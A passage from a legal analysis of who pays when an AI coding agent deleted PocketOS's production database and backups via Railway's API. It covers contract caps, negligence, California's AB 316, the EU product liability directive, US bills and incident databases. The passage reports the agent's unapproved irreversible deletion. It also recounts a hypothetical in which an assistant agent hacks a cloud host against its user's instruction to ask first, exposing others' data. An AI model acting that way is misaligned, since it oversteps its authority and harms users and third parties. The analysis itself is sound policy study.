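The rule has exceptions. English courts allow recovery when a defendant has assumed responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, as a bank may do when it vouches for a customer. California allows it when the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a builder hired by its landlord, because the work was meant to benefit the restaurant. A rental firm could argue that Railway knew software companies store other businesses' records. But Railway provides the same service to everyone, and in 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to compensate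 businesses that lost trade after a gas leak, because the gas company had not undertaken to do anything for them in particular. Fraud claims can also be exempt, and the rule does not apply to claims for bodily injury.

### What the suppliers' terms provide

The table compares three business agreements: Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* for Cursor, and Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026).

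| | Anthropic | Anysphere (Cursor) | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's responsibility | Deciding whether outputs need human review | All risks of letting the agent run code without confirmation | All use of the access Railway provides, and its own backups |
| Lost data | Excluded, as a kind of indirect loss | Excluded, "whether direct or indirect" | Excluded, along with interruption and recovery |
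| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Stated exception for gross negligence | None | For the cap only | For the cap and the exclusions |
| Customer must cover claims by others over | Its data, or use that breaks certain rules | Infringing data, or use that breaks the agreement | Its own negligence, among other things |

The terms that bound PocketOS depend on its plan and the date. Anysphere's current agreement protects a SpaceX affiliate, and SpaceX has since renamed Cursor (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). Small customers can recover less, because Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cap its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have the same cap and make the user responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes. For trial features, Anthropic's *Service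 Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

Anysphere's clause on unconfirmed code applies only to customers who enable that feature. If PocketOS had left approvals on and a bug bypassed them, PocketOS would not have accepted the risk under that clause. It might also have a claim for breach of contract, because the business agreement promises that the product will substantially match its documentation, and Crane says the documentation advertised protection against destructive commands. The cap and the exclusion for lost data would still apply.

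Railway's agreement also limits the duties the parties owe each other to those in the contract, which is an attempt to remove the duty of care itself. Railway does promise reasonable safeguards against accidental alteration of data, but if it breaches that promise and does not fix the problem, the customer's only remedy is to leave. Although Railway sells daily, weekly and monthly backups, its enterprise customers agree that its service is not meant to be the only place they keep their data.

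PocketOS used Anthropic's model through Cursor and probably had no contract with Anthropic for that use. Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of its model suppliers, but its liability cap protects only itself and its affiliates. Anthropic would therefore have to rely on the economic loss rule to defend against a claim by PocketOS.

### The worked example under these terms

The deployer that loses $200,000 itself and bears 40 percent of the fault recovers $70,000 from the host and $50,000 from the agent provider in negligence. If it pays the host $500 a month and the agent provider $200 a month under agreements like Railway's and Anysphere's, those agreements cap their liability at $6,000 and $2,400.

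| Who bears the loss | Negligence percentages | Only the caps apply | The exclusions apply too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $80,000 | $191,600 | $200,000 |
| Host | $70,000 | $6,000 | Nothing |
| Agent provider | $50,000 | $2,400 | Nothing |

The last column assumes that the whole loss is lost data, revenue and profits. Even without the exclusions, the deployer recovers only 7 percent of what it would recover under the jury's percentages.

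A customer of the deployer that suffers the $200,000 loss never agreed to the suppliers' caps, but the economic loss rule may still prevent it from recovering anything from them in negligence. The customer would then have only a contract claim against the deployer. A deployer that pays the customer in full will want $120,000 back from its suppliers. But contribution usually requires that the supplier was also liable to the customer, and Railway's cap applies to any liability "related to" its agreement.

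The indemnity could increase what the deployer owes. Railway's enterprise customers must cover third-party claims resulting from their negligence, with no cap. If the deployer's own customer overcomes the economic loss rule and collects the host's $70,000 share, a broad reading would make the deployer owe the host that $70,000 on top of its own $80,000. A narrower reading is more likely, because California courts generally want clear wording before making one party pay for another's active negligence, and the host's 35 percent share reflects the host's own fault.

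### When a court will not enforce the terms

Proving gross negligence is the most promising way to avoid a liability cap. In a 2007 case about a child who drowned at a city summer camp, California's Supreme Court held that a release cannot cover future gross negligence, which it described as an extreme departure from ordinary care. Anthropic's agreement has no exception for gross negligence, but California law governs the agreement for most customers outside Europe, so a court might impose that exception.

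If the host in the example were grossly negligent, an exception like Railway's would remove both the cap and the exclusion, and the deployer could seek the full $70,000. Under Anysphere's wording, gross negligence removes the cap but not the exclusion for lost data, so the deployer might still get nothing from the agent provider.

Railway's own conduct was probably not gross negligence. It left a known danger unfixed, but it kept off-site copies and warned about backups, which is evidence of some care.

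English law goes further and requires many standard terms between businesses to be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL*, a software error cost a council about £1.3 million, and the supplier relied on a £100,000 cap on its liability. The courts refused to enforce the cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), however, the Court of Appeal upheld a cap between two experienced companies and said such parties are usually the best judges of their own bargain.

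A British deployer may be unable to rely on the English reasonableness test if its contract is governed by foreign law. The test does not normally apply to such a contract unless the supplier chose that law mainly to avoid the test. Anthropic's agreement puts its British customers under Irish law, with arbitration in Dublin, and Anysphere's selects Texas law and Texas courts unless the customer's own law forbids it.

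### Whether contract is the right place to allocate the loss

Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contract to be "the primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. IMDA's working group also considered contracts an efficient way to allocate risk in advance. The best argument for this is that the deployer knows what its records are worth and can buy extra backups or insurance, whereas a host cannot tell whether a volume holds test data or an entire business's records. If the host had to cover every loss, customers with little to lose would subsidise those with a lot.

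Covering such losses need not cost much, though. If one customer in 1,000 had a $200,000 loss each year and the host bore 35 percent of it, the host would need an extra $70 a year from each customer, on fees of $6,000. If one customer in 50 had such a loss, the host would need an extra $1,400. A host knows its rate of such accidents much better than its customers do.

IMDA's group also warned that, if risk is left to the market, parties with little bargaining power, such as consumers, may end up accepting most of it. In this case, Anthropic caps what it owes Anysphere, Anysphere and Railway cap what they owe the deployer, and the deployer can cap what it owes the rental firms. The driver at the counter has nobody to pass the loss to. Shopping around hardly helps when suppliers offer similar terms, and a customer cannot put a price on a danger it doesn't know about, such as a domain token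 that can delete a database.

Contract therefore works better for some parts of the loss than for others. A deployer can reasonably accept the risk of keeping no second copy, because it knows what the data is worth and can make the copy. It makes much less sense for the deployer to carry the risk of a deletion route that only the host can change. Railway fixed that route within days without a court order, so reputation provides some incentive, but only after an accident that people hear about.

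### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike tests these rules on a much larger loss. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update to its Falcon software, and the resulting outage led Delta to cancel 7,000 flights. Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, according to Gizmodo.

CrowdStrike accepted that the update was faulty. According to ch-aviation, it argued that Georgia law did not let Delta sue in tort over the update and that the companies' contract allowed CrowdStrike to update Delta's systems. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

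Reports differ on how much else survived. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) says Delta can pursue much of its lawsuit. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes a much narrower case, without the fraud and product liability claims, in which the contract may cap the damages. ch-aviation mentions only two claims that Delta had withdrawn.

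CrowdStrike's factual defence resembles what PocketOS's suppliers would say about the missing backup. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains that CrowdStrike blamed the length of the disruption on Delta's outdated systems and refusal of help. In October 2024, CrowdStrike filed its own lawsuit alleging that Delta's negligence caused the excess cancellations. If that is right, the negligence helps explain the later days of disruption much more than the first hours, when well-kept systems would have failed too.

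The May 2025 ruling allowed the case to proceed towards discovery and trial. It decided only that Delta's allegations were sufficient, a low bar in Georgia, and left open whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. The cybersecurity specialist Ilia Kolochenko told Security Management that most security suppliers' contracts exclude or cap such damages, so a customer can win and still spend more on the lawsuit than it recovers. Delta can afford that risk with $550 million at stake, but a deployer with a $200,000 loss and an $8,400 cap would struggle to hire a lawyer.

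Delta also alleges that CrowdStrike sent the faulty update to Delta's computers without permission. PocketOS would struggle to make a similar argument because it had put the agent to work.

### Insurance

A deployer that cannot recover from its suppliers may turn to its own insurer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that insurers priced without considering agents. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Standard American general liability policies had already stated that electronic data is not tangible property, so a deployer would probably need a cyber policy to cover a deleted database.

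Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in a larger market for such insurance, but the report's recommendations suggest what insurers may start to demand. These include performance tests, deliberate attempts to make an agent fail, details of its safeguards, and a forensic report before they settle a large claim. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature governance for autonomous agents.

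An insurer that pays the deployer normally takes over its claims against the suppliers, subject to the same caps, so it is unlikely to recover the money from them. It therefore has a reason to require a separate backup before selling the policy. Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding, for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply AI models, because three of them account for over 80 percent of deployments and one defect could produce claims from many deployers at once. After a deletion, a broadly worded exclusion like this would reopen the dispute about causes, with the insurer blaming the model's wrong guess and the deployer blaming its own missing backup.

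## Liability laws and proposals applied to the same case

In the worked example, negligence law entitles the deployer to $120,000 of its $200,000 loss, but its suppliers' contract terms remove nearly all of that. The economic loss rule may prevent a customer with the same loss from recovering anything from the host or the agent provider. A driver who finds no booking at the counter and pays $300 extra for another car will probably recover nothing from any company involved in the deletion.

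A new liability scheme improves on this if it compensates at least one of the three, or if it gives one of the companies a stronger reason to supply the safeguard it left out. A California statute is already in force, and a European directive applies from 9 December 2026. A British statute on self-driving cars could serve as a model. The rest are bills, drafts and academic proposals.

### California's ban on blaming the agent

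California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

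Legislators added those permissions in September 2025. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316 Third Reading* (2025) records that two trade groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that courts might read the bill as banning any evidence about an AI system. The bill does not create strict liability, meaning liability without fault, although TechNet objected that it would. A claimant who sues in negligence must still prove that the defendant was careless.

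The permissions give defendants broad scope to argue about missing safeguards. The California Legislature's *AB 316 Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, gives an example close to the database case. A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing how it handles road closures. The software misreads a closure and accelerates the car, which injures a pedestrian. Under the statute, the company may argue that the carmaker was also at fault for not fitting a manual override, which is a latent condition.

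The analysis then says that the pedestrian's damages would fall in proportion to the fault of other parties, which is wrong for most of the money. California reduces damages for the claimant's own fault. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of non-economic harm such as pain. The $200,000 database loss is entirely economic, so a customer who overcomes the economic loss rule could collect all of it from any liable company. The argument about the missing delay or backup would affect only how the companies reimburse each other. A deployer that sues for its own loss would still have its damages reduced by 40 percent for its own carelessness.

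The statute may not apply to a host like Railway, which did not develop or modify PocketOS's agent and was not obviously "using" AI when it carried out the agent's command. Railway may therefore still be able to blame a "rogue customer AI" in a California court. It would gain little, because the agent's mistake would not excuse the missing delay, and a jury should not assign the agent a percentage of the fault.

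A developer barred from arguing that the agent acted on its own can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and could use much the same evidence. That argument is easier to answer, because a claimant needs to show only that the type of harm was foreseeable.

AB 316 changes none of the figures in the worked example. The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no defendant that had succeeded by blaming an AI's autonomy. It cited the failed attempt by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars. The law firm Baker Botts considers the defence "always legally questionable" and thinks courts would probably have rejected it even without the statute. The statute may still affect how defendants argue, since a company that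 cannot blame its agent has more reason to show which other company left out a safeguard.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took every care. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 because the original wording left products launched on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one. Agents already on sale stay under the old rules unless an update changes them substantially, and courts will have to decide which updates do.

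The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Its rules on harm with more than one cause favor claimants. In an example involving private data, a woman asks an agent to tidy her family photographs, and it deletes the archive she keeps with a cloud host. She pays a specialist €2,000 to recover the files.

If the agent and the host's software were both defective, Article 12 lets her collect the full €2,000 from either company. Under Article 13, the agent provider owes her the same amount even if someone else's act or omission, such as a missing deletion delay, contributed to the damage. Under Article 15, neither company can use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to her. The company that pays may then seek reimbursement from the other under national law.

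Her lack of a backup could still count against her, because Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. A 25 percent reduction, for example, would leave her with €1,500. The European Union's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, include the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update. Somebody who paid a host to keep her photographs safe has a better excuse. If she had a backup and could restore the files at no cost, she would normally have no material loss to claim.

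Her case would also be easier to prove than a negligence claim. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as session logs. The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to comply, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Deleting an archive while tidying it may well count as such a malfunction. If she establishes a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant may rebut each of these presumptions.

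The directive has two rules that fit latent conditions in a host's software. In judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it, and these now include agents that send commands to a host. The court must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. The European Union's example is a smoke alarm, but a backup that is deleted along with the original fits the description just as well. A host could not rely on a warning in its documentation, because a warning does not make a defective product safe. The host might argue that it sells a service, which the directive does not cover as such, but the program that receives delete commands is software, and the directive covers software however the supplier delivers it.

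An agent's unpredictability is only a limited defence. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Article 11 protects a manufacturer if no one could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but news outlets had already reported on coding agents deleting databases before PocketOS lost its data.

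None of this helps PocketOS or any business like it. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive covers destroyed data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. PocketOS and most rental firms are companies, so they cannot claim. A sole trader who rents out cars is a natural person, but her booking records are professional data. The rule is stricter for data than for objects, since a person can claim for a laptop used for both work and family life but not for files used for both.

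The driver's claim also fails because the lost booking was in a professional database and the $300 is pure economic loss, which the directive does not cover by itself. All three claimants keep any rights they have under national contract and negligence law.

The European Union says it excludes professional data because the directive aims to protect individuals and because covering such data could lead to too much litigation. But small businesses often have little more bargaining power than consumers, and the exclusion leaves their suppliers with no new reason to protect them. The directive helps them only indirectly, because a host that adds a deletion delay for private customers will probably give it to business customers who use the same software. It gives a host that serves only businesses no reason to add the delay.

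### American bills and a draft from the American Law Institute

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill-tracking site PolicySoup lists it as in committee. The bill would create a federal right to sue AI developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness for the last of these.

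The bill counts financial injury as harm, so an individual claimant would not face the economic loss rule. The bill is less clear about whether companies can sue. Its headings mention harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the clause that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. On a natural reading, the driver could sue for $300, but PocketOS and an incorporated rental firm could not sue. A rental business run by one person could sue for the full $200,000.

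Those claimants would sue Anthropic or Cursor, because the bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. A court could infer a defect from the incident itself if defects ordinarily cause such incidents and this one was not due solely to other causes. A missing backup would not defeat that inference, because it worsened the loss without causing the deletion. A claimant who alleged a defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. In the database case, that could be an approval step for irreversible commands, if it would have prevented the deletion.

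The bill is far more lenient towards deployers. A deployer would be liable only if it substantially modified the AI system or intentionally misused it, and careless token storage doesn't count as either. If the developer was in the lawsuit and could pay, the court would have to dismiss a deployer that had done neither, if the deployer asked. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, however, the deployer would be liable in its place and could seek reimbursement. State law would survive unless it conflicted with the bill, so customers could still sue the deployer for breach of contract. But the federal claim would give a deployer hardly any reason to keep a separate backup.

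One clause on shared fault seems to contradict itself. Where the developer and the deployer both contributed to a harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally covers the whole loss, while "portion" suggests a share. If a deployer's modification and the developer's careless design were both necessary for a $200,000 loss, each company's conduct caused the whole loss. A court could read the clause as making each company liable for the full $200,000, or for only the percentage a jury assigned to it.

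Another part of the bill might help PocketOS. It would bar a developer from using a contract with a deployer to "unreasonably" limit the developer's liability under federal or state law for harm that the bill covers. If a court struck down the agent provider's cap and its exclusion of lost data, the deployer in the worked example could seek up to $50,000 under state law, instead of $2,400 or nothing. The host's terms would stand unless the host was also a developer. The bill's definition of AI might include Railway's deletion interface, because it covers software that facilitates "actions" by any "algorithmic or computational methods", but a judge would probably hesitate to call an ordinary delete command artificial intelligence.

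If Congress passed the bill, it would apply to earlier incidents as long as the claimant sued after it became law. The bill has no clause about a claimant's own fault, which is a serious omission because a sole trader with no copy of her records might recover all her losses.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers by giving them immunity from many claims when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI in work for clients. Developers would have to publish certain technical documentation and would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly. The bill would probably not affect the PocketOS case, because programmers do not usually need a professional licence. But suppose an accountant's agent deleted a client's ledgers, causing a $200,000 loss, and the agent's provider was 25 percent at fault but had immunity. Under several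 liability, the client could not recover the provider's $50,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the accountant and the host would have to cover it. The provider would have a reason to describe its product's weaknesses, which might help the accountant work around them, but less reason to fix them.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model bill for American states. The bill would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability among the parties in a model's "value chain". To judge whether a model was defective, courts would consider its control mechanisms, safety protocols and pre-release testing, which would direct attention to Anthropic's safeguards. Railway controlled the deletion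 delay, but it is probably not part of the value chain because it neither supplied nor deployed the model.

The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, is also working on AI. In October 2024 its council approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the project aims to derive principles for assigning responsibility from existing tort doctrines, and the Institute may later consider whether the subject needs something broader. The project's participants include Ramakrishnan, Wright and Bublick, and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for 26 June 2026. Only members and project participants can read the drafts, so courts have nothing from the project to apply yet.

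### Strict liability with one party paying first

Under all these schemes, claimants must find a defendant who was careless or whose product was defective. IMDA's working group also considered requiring one party to pay immediately and resolve who was at fault later, using a hypothetical case in which the host is a victim.

Alice uses a personal-assistant agent from company Y. She has told it to ask permission before sensitive or high-impact actions. One night she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document stored with a cloud host, Z, which is down for maintenance. The agent writes in its reasoning that it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. It hacks into Z's servers, causing further downtime, and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers become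 victims of identity theft.

The working group considered what each party could have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and disclosed how reliably the model asks for confirmation. Y could have tested whether the agent tended to act illegally. The tool that operated the browser worked correctly, so its supplier was at fault only if the tool should have blocked the agent's actions. Alice had given a sensible instruction, and having to monitor the agent constantly would defeat the purpose of an assistant. The group recognised that everyone might have taken reasonable care, which would leave Z and its customers uncompensated.

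In the hypothetical, Z has industry-standard security. Less security could reduce the damages Z recovers and make it liable to the customers whose documents leaked. The group left open whether a host must also take precautions specifically against agents, and suggested that the answer may depend on whether the host knew agents were using its service or wanted them to. Railway is in a weaker position than Z on that test, because it knew that programs, including customers' automated scripts, routinely used its deletion route.

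IMDA describes two versions of strict liability. In one, the developer, the agent provider and the deployer are all liable from the start, and the claimant may sue any of them. In the other, the law names one company to pay first, chosen for its financial strength or its closeness to the claimant. Either way, the companies then divide the liability among themselves, partly according to how much control each had.

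In the database case, the second version could make the deployer pay its customer $200,000 immediately, without the customer having to prove whose safeguard was missing. The deployer would then seek $70,000 from the host and $50,000 from the agent provider. But if the caps in the suppliers' contracts also applied to those claims, it would get back at most $8,400. The deployer would then bear almost the entire loss, and the host would have no financial reason to add a delay. A scheme of this kind therefore has to override the caps on claims between the companies as well as protect the claimant. It also has to include the host, which is not on the group's list of strictly liable companies.

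Some members objected that strict liability suits dangerous activities and defective products, whose risks have clearer limits than an agent's. Companies might stay out of a market if they had to pay for every consequence. Others feared that users would become careless, and that developers that invested in safety would be treated the same as those that did not. The last objection is weaker if the companies later divide the damages by fault, since a careful developer would then get most of its money back, though it would still have to wait and to pay for a technical dispute that could last years.

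The group's compromises include capping strict liability or restricting it to high-risk uses, to harm to consumers, or to victims close to the agent. A consumer-only rule would exclude PocketOS and the rental firms. A rule that stopped one step away from the deployer would cover the firms but not their drivers. A cap would suit the database case best, because it would limit the companies' exposure without excluding a whole class of victims.

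Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 set up a pay-first scheme. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, even if nobody was careless. The insurer may then claim against anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the carmaker. The victim's own negligence reduces the compensation. Few cars have been allowed to drive themselves on British roads, so courts have had little chance to test the Act.

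The Act deals sensibly with one kind of missing safeguard. If an accident happens because the insured owner failed to install a safety-critical software update that they knew or should have known about, the policy may exclude the owner's own injuries. The insurer must still pay other victims, but may then recover the money from the owner if the policy allows. A similar rule for agents could ensure that a rental firm was paid even if the deployer had kept no backup, while letting the insurer recover the money from the deployer.

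Copying the Act would not be enough, however. It works because British drivers must have insurance, so every victim has an obvious and solvent company to claim from. Deployers of agents do not have to be insured. The Act also covers only injury and property damage, not purely financial loss. The insurer can claim only from someone who was liable to the victim, and the host may not have been liable because of the economic loss rule.

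The table compares the schemes on the worked example. The last row shows how a pay-first scheme would apply if lawmakers extended it to financial loss and did not limit it to consumers.

| Scheme | Deployer's own $200,000 loss | Customer's $200,000 loss | Driver's $300 loss | Who gains a reason to add safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | $120,000 in negligence, less under the contracts | Up to $200,000 if the economic loss rule does not apply | Probably nothing | Nobody |
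| EU directive | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Suppliers that also hold private data |
| AI LEAD Act | No federal claim for a company, but perhaps up to $50,000 if the agent provider's terms fall | Up to $200,000 for a sole trader, probably nothing for a company | Up to $300 | Developers and agent providers |
| Pay-first scheme | Nothing, if it covers only harm to others | $200,000 | $300, unless the scheme stops at direct customers | The first payer, and others it can recover from |

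No scheme in the table gives the deployer a reliable claim for its own loss, even if the deployer took reasonable precautions and lost its data through a deletion route that only its host could fix.

### Scholarly proposals and latent conditions

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to decide cases like this from the interaction log, the timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. The court would classify the harmful step by asking four questions:

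1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by being irreversible, without confirmation?

PocketOS had set a goal, and the agent deleted the volume to remove an obstacle to that goal. Yao would therefore classify the deletion as an unauthorised means that the agent chose to reach an authorised end. In a similar example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship.

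In such cases Yao borrows the rule that a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the methods an independent contractor chooses. Since nobody can sue the agent, liability passes to whichever company let it take a high-risk step without a check. In the PocketOS case, that company appears to be Cursor. PocketOS would share the fault if it had knowingly given the agent broad authority, but Crane says he did not know what the token could do. Requiring knowledge sets too high a bar for sharing fault here, since a software company should at least find out what a stored token can do.

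If the log instead shows no connection between the user's goal and the harmful step, the user is no longer liable, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", in which the employee abandons the job for purposes of their own and the employer stops being liable. So if the agent had deleted the database while pursuing some project of its own, the deployer would no longer owe its $80,000 share. But a separate backup would have saved the records in either case, so the agent's reason for deleting them has no bearing on whether the deployer should have kept one.

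The log also starts too late to show most latent conditions. It can show that the agent found a token and that nobody approved the deletion, but probably not why Railway stored backups on the same volume, why its API had no delay, or why PocketOS's own copy was three months old. Some of those decisions were made at a company that may never have seen the log. The Railway customer who lost a database through the same deletion route on 13 April mentioned no agent, so there may have been no interaction log.

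Yao's framework is stronger on evidence and on the agent provider's duties. If the company that controlled the logs failed to keep them, a court could infer that the logs would have hurt its case, or require it to prove it was not at fault. Agents would also have to describe any irreversible action and get approval before taking it. A user who knowingly switched that protection off would bear more of the fault. Yao accepts that people may get used to approving such requests, as Anthropic's testers evidently did. An agent provider could therefore have met Yao's standard in full without preventing the PocketOS deletion.

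Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's *Locating Fault for AI Harms* (2025) deals better with such conditions. It uses systems theory, a safety engineering approach that explains accidents by how organisations control risk across a whole system. Fault can lie with any company in the supply chain that had the means to manage a risk and did so badly, even if another company's product made the final error. On this approach, the case centres on Railway's decision to protect deletions through the dashboard but not through the API, and on PocketOS's failure to keep a recent backup.

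A systems approach has the same weakness as Reason's model, because a court would still have to decide which omissions were careless. The court would also have to set each party's percentage, and a map of who controlled each risk does not show whether Railway's share should be 35 percent or 50.

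## How incident reports assign causes

A court needs to know what happened before it can decide who was careless, and the first account often comes from an incident report. The report usually includes an incident attribution, a statement of what caused the incident and who was involved, which can influence insurers, journalists and lawyers long before a trial. But the people who write these reports are mostly trying to prevent the next accident, so the causes they list may include some that are worth fixing but that nobody should be held liable for.

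### Safety investigations and damages claims

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, normally names a probable cause and any contributing factors. In March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. In Reason's terms, the operator's inattention was the active failure, and the omissions by Uber and Arizona were latent conditions.

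Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over the accident, so a claimant cannot put the report's conclusions before a jury.

The usual reason for this rule is to encourage candour, since an engineer who expects her statements to be read out in court will talk to a lawyer before she talks to an investigator. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that uncertainty about liability can also discourage AI companies from documenting and sharing what went wrong.

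The rule also keeps jurors from misreading the term "probable cause". An investigator can name a probable cause without implying that the other causes mattered less to the outcome, but jurors might assume they did. Suppose an official report on the $200,000 database loss named the agent's error as the probable cause and the host's missing delay as a contributing factor. If that wording persuaded a jury to cut the host's share from 35 to 15 percent, the host would owe the customer $30,000 instead of $70,000 under several liability, even though the loss depended just as much on the missing delay.

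The main objection is that victims need the findings. A rental firm that lost its bookings has never seen the agent's session log or Railway's design records, and it would have to sue to demand them. A public investigator could obtain both and pay experts to interpret them, and making the firm repeat that work seems wasteful.

The NTSB's rules partly address this objection. They separate the Board's conclusions from its staff's factual reports, which courts can admit, and they let investigators testify about facts but not about the probable cause. The rules still favour companies in one respect, because manufacturers and operators can join an investigation as parties and contribute technical staff, while people who represent claimants cannot. A company may therefore understand an accident months before the people injured in it do.

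A similar division would suit AI agents if victims received the facts at the same time as the companies. The rental firm would get the log, the token's permissions and the history of the deletion route, but the investigator's ranking of causes would stay out of court. A firm that could not afford an expert would still lack the analysis, but it would no longer lose simply because another company held all the evidence.

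### PocketOS in two public databases

Nothing like the NTSB exists for AI agents. Most public records of their accidents are in databases built from news articles, and two of these cover the PocketOS deletion.

The AI Incident Database lists it as incident 1469, with three press reports. The entry names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as the alleged developers and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. It also lists PocketOS and its customers among those harmed. The two-sentence summary, which is fair for its length, mentions the token's broad powers and says that Railway later helped to recover the data and "patch safeguards".

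Much of this detail is lost when the incident is sorted into categories. Software classified the entry under a taxonomy from the MIT AI Risk Repository and entered "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause. It labelled the deletion unintentional and put it under "lack of capability or robustness". No field records a missing safeguard, so a researcher who counted entries by cause would count PocketOS as a failure of AI alone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the taxonomy was made to classify risks and that others later applied it to incidents.

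The AI Incident Database also records little about Railway's part in the incident. Its *Railway API* page lists the interface as an implicated system, but the company neither developed nor deployed the AI, and the database has no role for a host that designed the deletion route.

The closest known match to the PocketOS deletion happened on 13 April, when another Railway customer lost a live database through the same command. That customer mentioned no AI, so the accident does not belong in an AI incident database. The PocketOS entry's list of similar incidents, which software compiles by comparing text, instead includes a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017. The incident database is therefore useful for finding patterns in the behaviour of AI, but not in Railway's deletions.

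The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from the news. Its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, is largely AI-generated, and a notice warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The entry attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database and backups, and it doesn't mention Railway or the token. It reports significant data loss but not that Railway recovered the data.

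A reader of the OECD entry would conclude that PocketOS needed a better model. The entry's explanation is also very close to the defense that California's AB 316 bars, which is that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

These databases are more useful in court as evidence of notice, which does not depend on whether an entry gets the causes right.

### A framework made for agents

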